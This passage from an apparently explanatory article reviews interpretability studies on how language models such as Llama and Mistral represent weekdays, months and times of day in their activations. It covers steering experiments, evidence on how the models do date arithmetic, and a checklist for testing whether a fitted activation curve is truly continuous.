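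Gupta and colleagues found small shifts in the same directions in Llama. They combined each weekday with 22 clock times, in sentences such as "It was 3 pm on Monday." The largest shift was 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. If position on the ring tracked time through the whole week, the hours of one day would spread over about 51°, or up to 26° on either side of the day's average. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts similar in size to those from clock times. Almost all the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the weekday plane.

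Even a small shift might matter to later layers, so Gupta and colleagues steered the model on prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". They used the model's probabilities for 625 ways of writing a time to calculate the average predicted hour. Moving the weekday's activation up to halfway towards a neighbouring day changed this average by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. If the activations worked like a clock for the whole week, moving halfway to the next day would correspond to a shift of 12 hours.

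The weekday token influences the predicted hour, but through other directions. Gupta and colleagues took the difference between activations for late and early times, removed the part along the ring, and scaled the remainder to the same length as the movement along the ring. Steering with it moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, while a random direction of the same length had almost no effect. This is their most convincing experiment because it shows that the method can change the hour when it uses the right direction. It is strong evidence against the weekday ring representing time within the day.

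### Uncertainty and ordinary text

A point between two days could instead represent uncertainty about which day it is. Gupta and colleagues varied the wording of the earlier two-day prompts from "always" on one day and "never" on the other, through an even split, to the reverse. As the wording became more balanced, the activations moved inwards along the spoke of one of the two days. For pairs of days two apart, their average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius. The angle to the nearest spoke hardly changed.

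Once the wording favoured the other day, 76% to 95% of the activations lay along that day's spoke. Five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including percentages, gave the same pattern.

These results fit the picture of seven spokes, but they test continuity less well than the clock times do. Tuesday lies halfway along the ring between Monday and Wednesday, so that point would be a strange way to represent uncertainty between the two. Neighbouring days would be a fair test, but their clusters are too close to separate cleanly.

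Ordinary web text didn't fill the gaps between weekdays either. Removing the shift shared by all seven weekday variants of a text left the seven clusters of activations described earlier, and different contexts did not systematically rotate the ring. If the remaining scatter is normally distributed and equal in all directions within the plane, only about 0.6% of activations would lie closer to a neighbouring day's average than to their own day's.

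However, Gupta and colleagues read these activations at the weekday token, which can only be one of seven names. One would therefore expect seven clusters there, even if the model represents intermediate times at other tokens.

The most important limit of the study, which Gupta and colleagues acknowledge, is that weekdays are discrete and so especially likely to show separate states. They leave continuous concepts such as colour for future work. They also note that the high sensitivity between days could result from how the spline fills the gaps, and that the circular arrangement is not spurious. Their results are good reason to distrust the weekday ring between days, but they don't show that curves for release years or a car's position have the same problem.

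### Whether the model calculates with the circle

A model could use the ring for calculation even though only seven points on it are meaningful. To find the day two days after Monday, it could start at Monday and move two sevenths of the way around.

Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". They fitted a linear map from the top five principal components of the weekday token's activations to points on a circle, with one point for each day. Then they moved an activation to another day's point and replaced the rest of it with the average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with the other day's activation.

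They also tried points throughout the disc in layer 5 of Mistral 7B and recorded the model's top answer for each. The answer depended mainly on the point's angle. This result is equally consistent with seven spokes and a continuous ring, because the top answer can only change in steps.

The interventions show that the circle at the weekday token affects the answer, but not that the model calculates by rotating around it. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B instead adds ordinary numbers, then converts the sum to a day or month.

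To find where the addition happens, they kept the model fixed and searched its activations for small subspaces that hold the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. If a subspace holds one of these quantities, copying the part of an activation that lies in it from one prompt to another should change the model's answer as if only that quantity had changed. At the last token, just before the feed-forward part of layer 18, this worked in over 95% of cases for both the starting month and the number of months to add. Just after that part, copying the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often, and copying the answer worked almost every time. The addition must therefore happen largely in that feed-forward part.

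About 0.2% of the neurons in the feed-forward part of layer 18, 28 in all, do most of this addition. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that part left it at 86%. The neurons that matter for weekdays and months are all among these 28. Their responses repeat as the sum increases, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, not the periods of 7 or 12 that one would expect from rotation around a weekday or month circle.

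Feucht and colleagues also steered the model's answers to questions about weekdays and months, using directions learned only from ordinary addition. They had to make the components in these directions ten times their normal size, which suggests that the directions don't fully control the answer. They studied only one model and only forward steps in time, so the model might use a different method for questions such as "which month is four months before July?"

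The two studies are compatible. The circle at the weekday token can represent the starting day even if the model doesn't use it to add the days. The ring that Wurgaft and colleagues steered at layer 28 appears after the addition, so moving along it changes an answer the model has already computed. This is useful for controlling the output, but it doesn't show how the model reached the answer.

### Testing a curve for continuity

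These experiments suggest several checks for anyone who wants to interpret or steer between the values used to fit a curve:

- **Leave out intermediate values.** For release years, one could fit the curve without any titles from 1984 to 1986 and compare its point for 1985 with the average activation of the omitted titles. Steering to that point should also make the model answer 1985. A concept without real intermediate values, such as the weekday, can't pass this test.
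- **Look for natural inputs in the gaps.** Individual activations should lie there, since an average can fall between two clusters. It helps to remove shifts caused by context, and to read a token whose wording doesn't restrict the concept to a few values.
- **Steer at an early layer.** Plot the change in output against distance along the curve, at several layers but always at the same token. Flat stretches at the fitted values and sharp changes between them are a warning sign, even if steering near the output looks smooth.
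- **Ask for the intermediate quantity.** If a position between two days is supposed to mean a time, moving there should change the predicted hour. A second direction that is known to change the hour shows whether the test could have detected an effect.
- **Match the controls.** The straight and curved paths should have the same endpoints and replace the same components in the same prompts. Both must actually reach the target output. A path of straight segments through the same averages tests whether the smooth bend adds anything, and random changes of equal length show the effect of disturbance alone.
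- **Compare with real outputs.** Distances to a spline through average outputs reward the very interpolation under test. Distances to outputs from unaltered prompts, including prompts with intermediate values, do not.

If a curve fails these checks, it can still describe the order and spacing of the known values. Steering should then aim for those values and not for the points between them.
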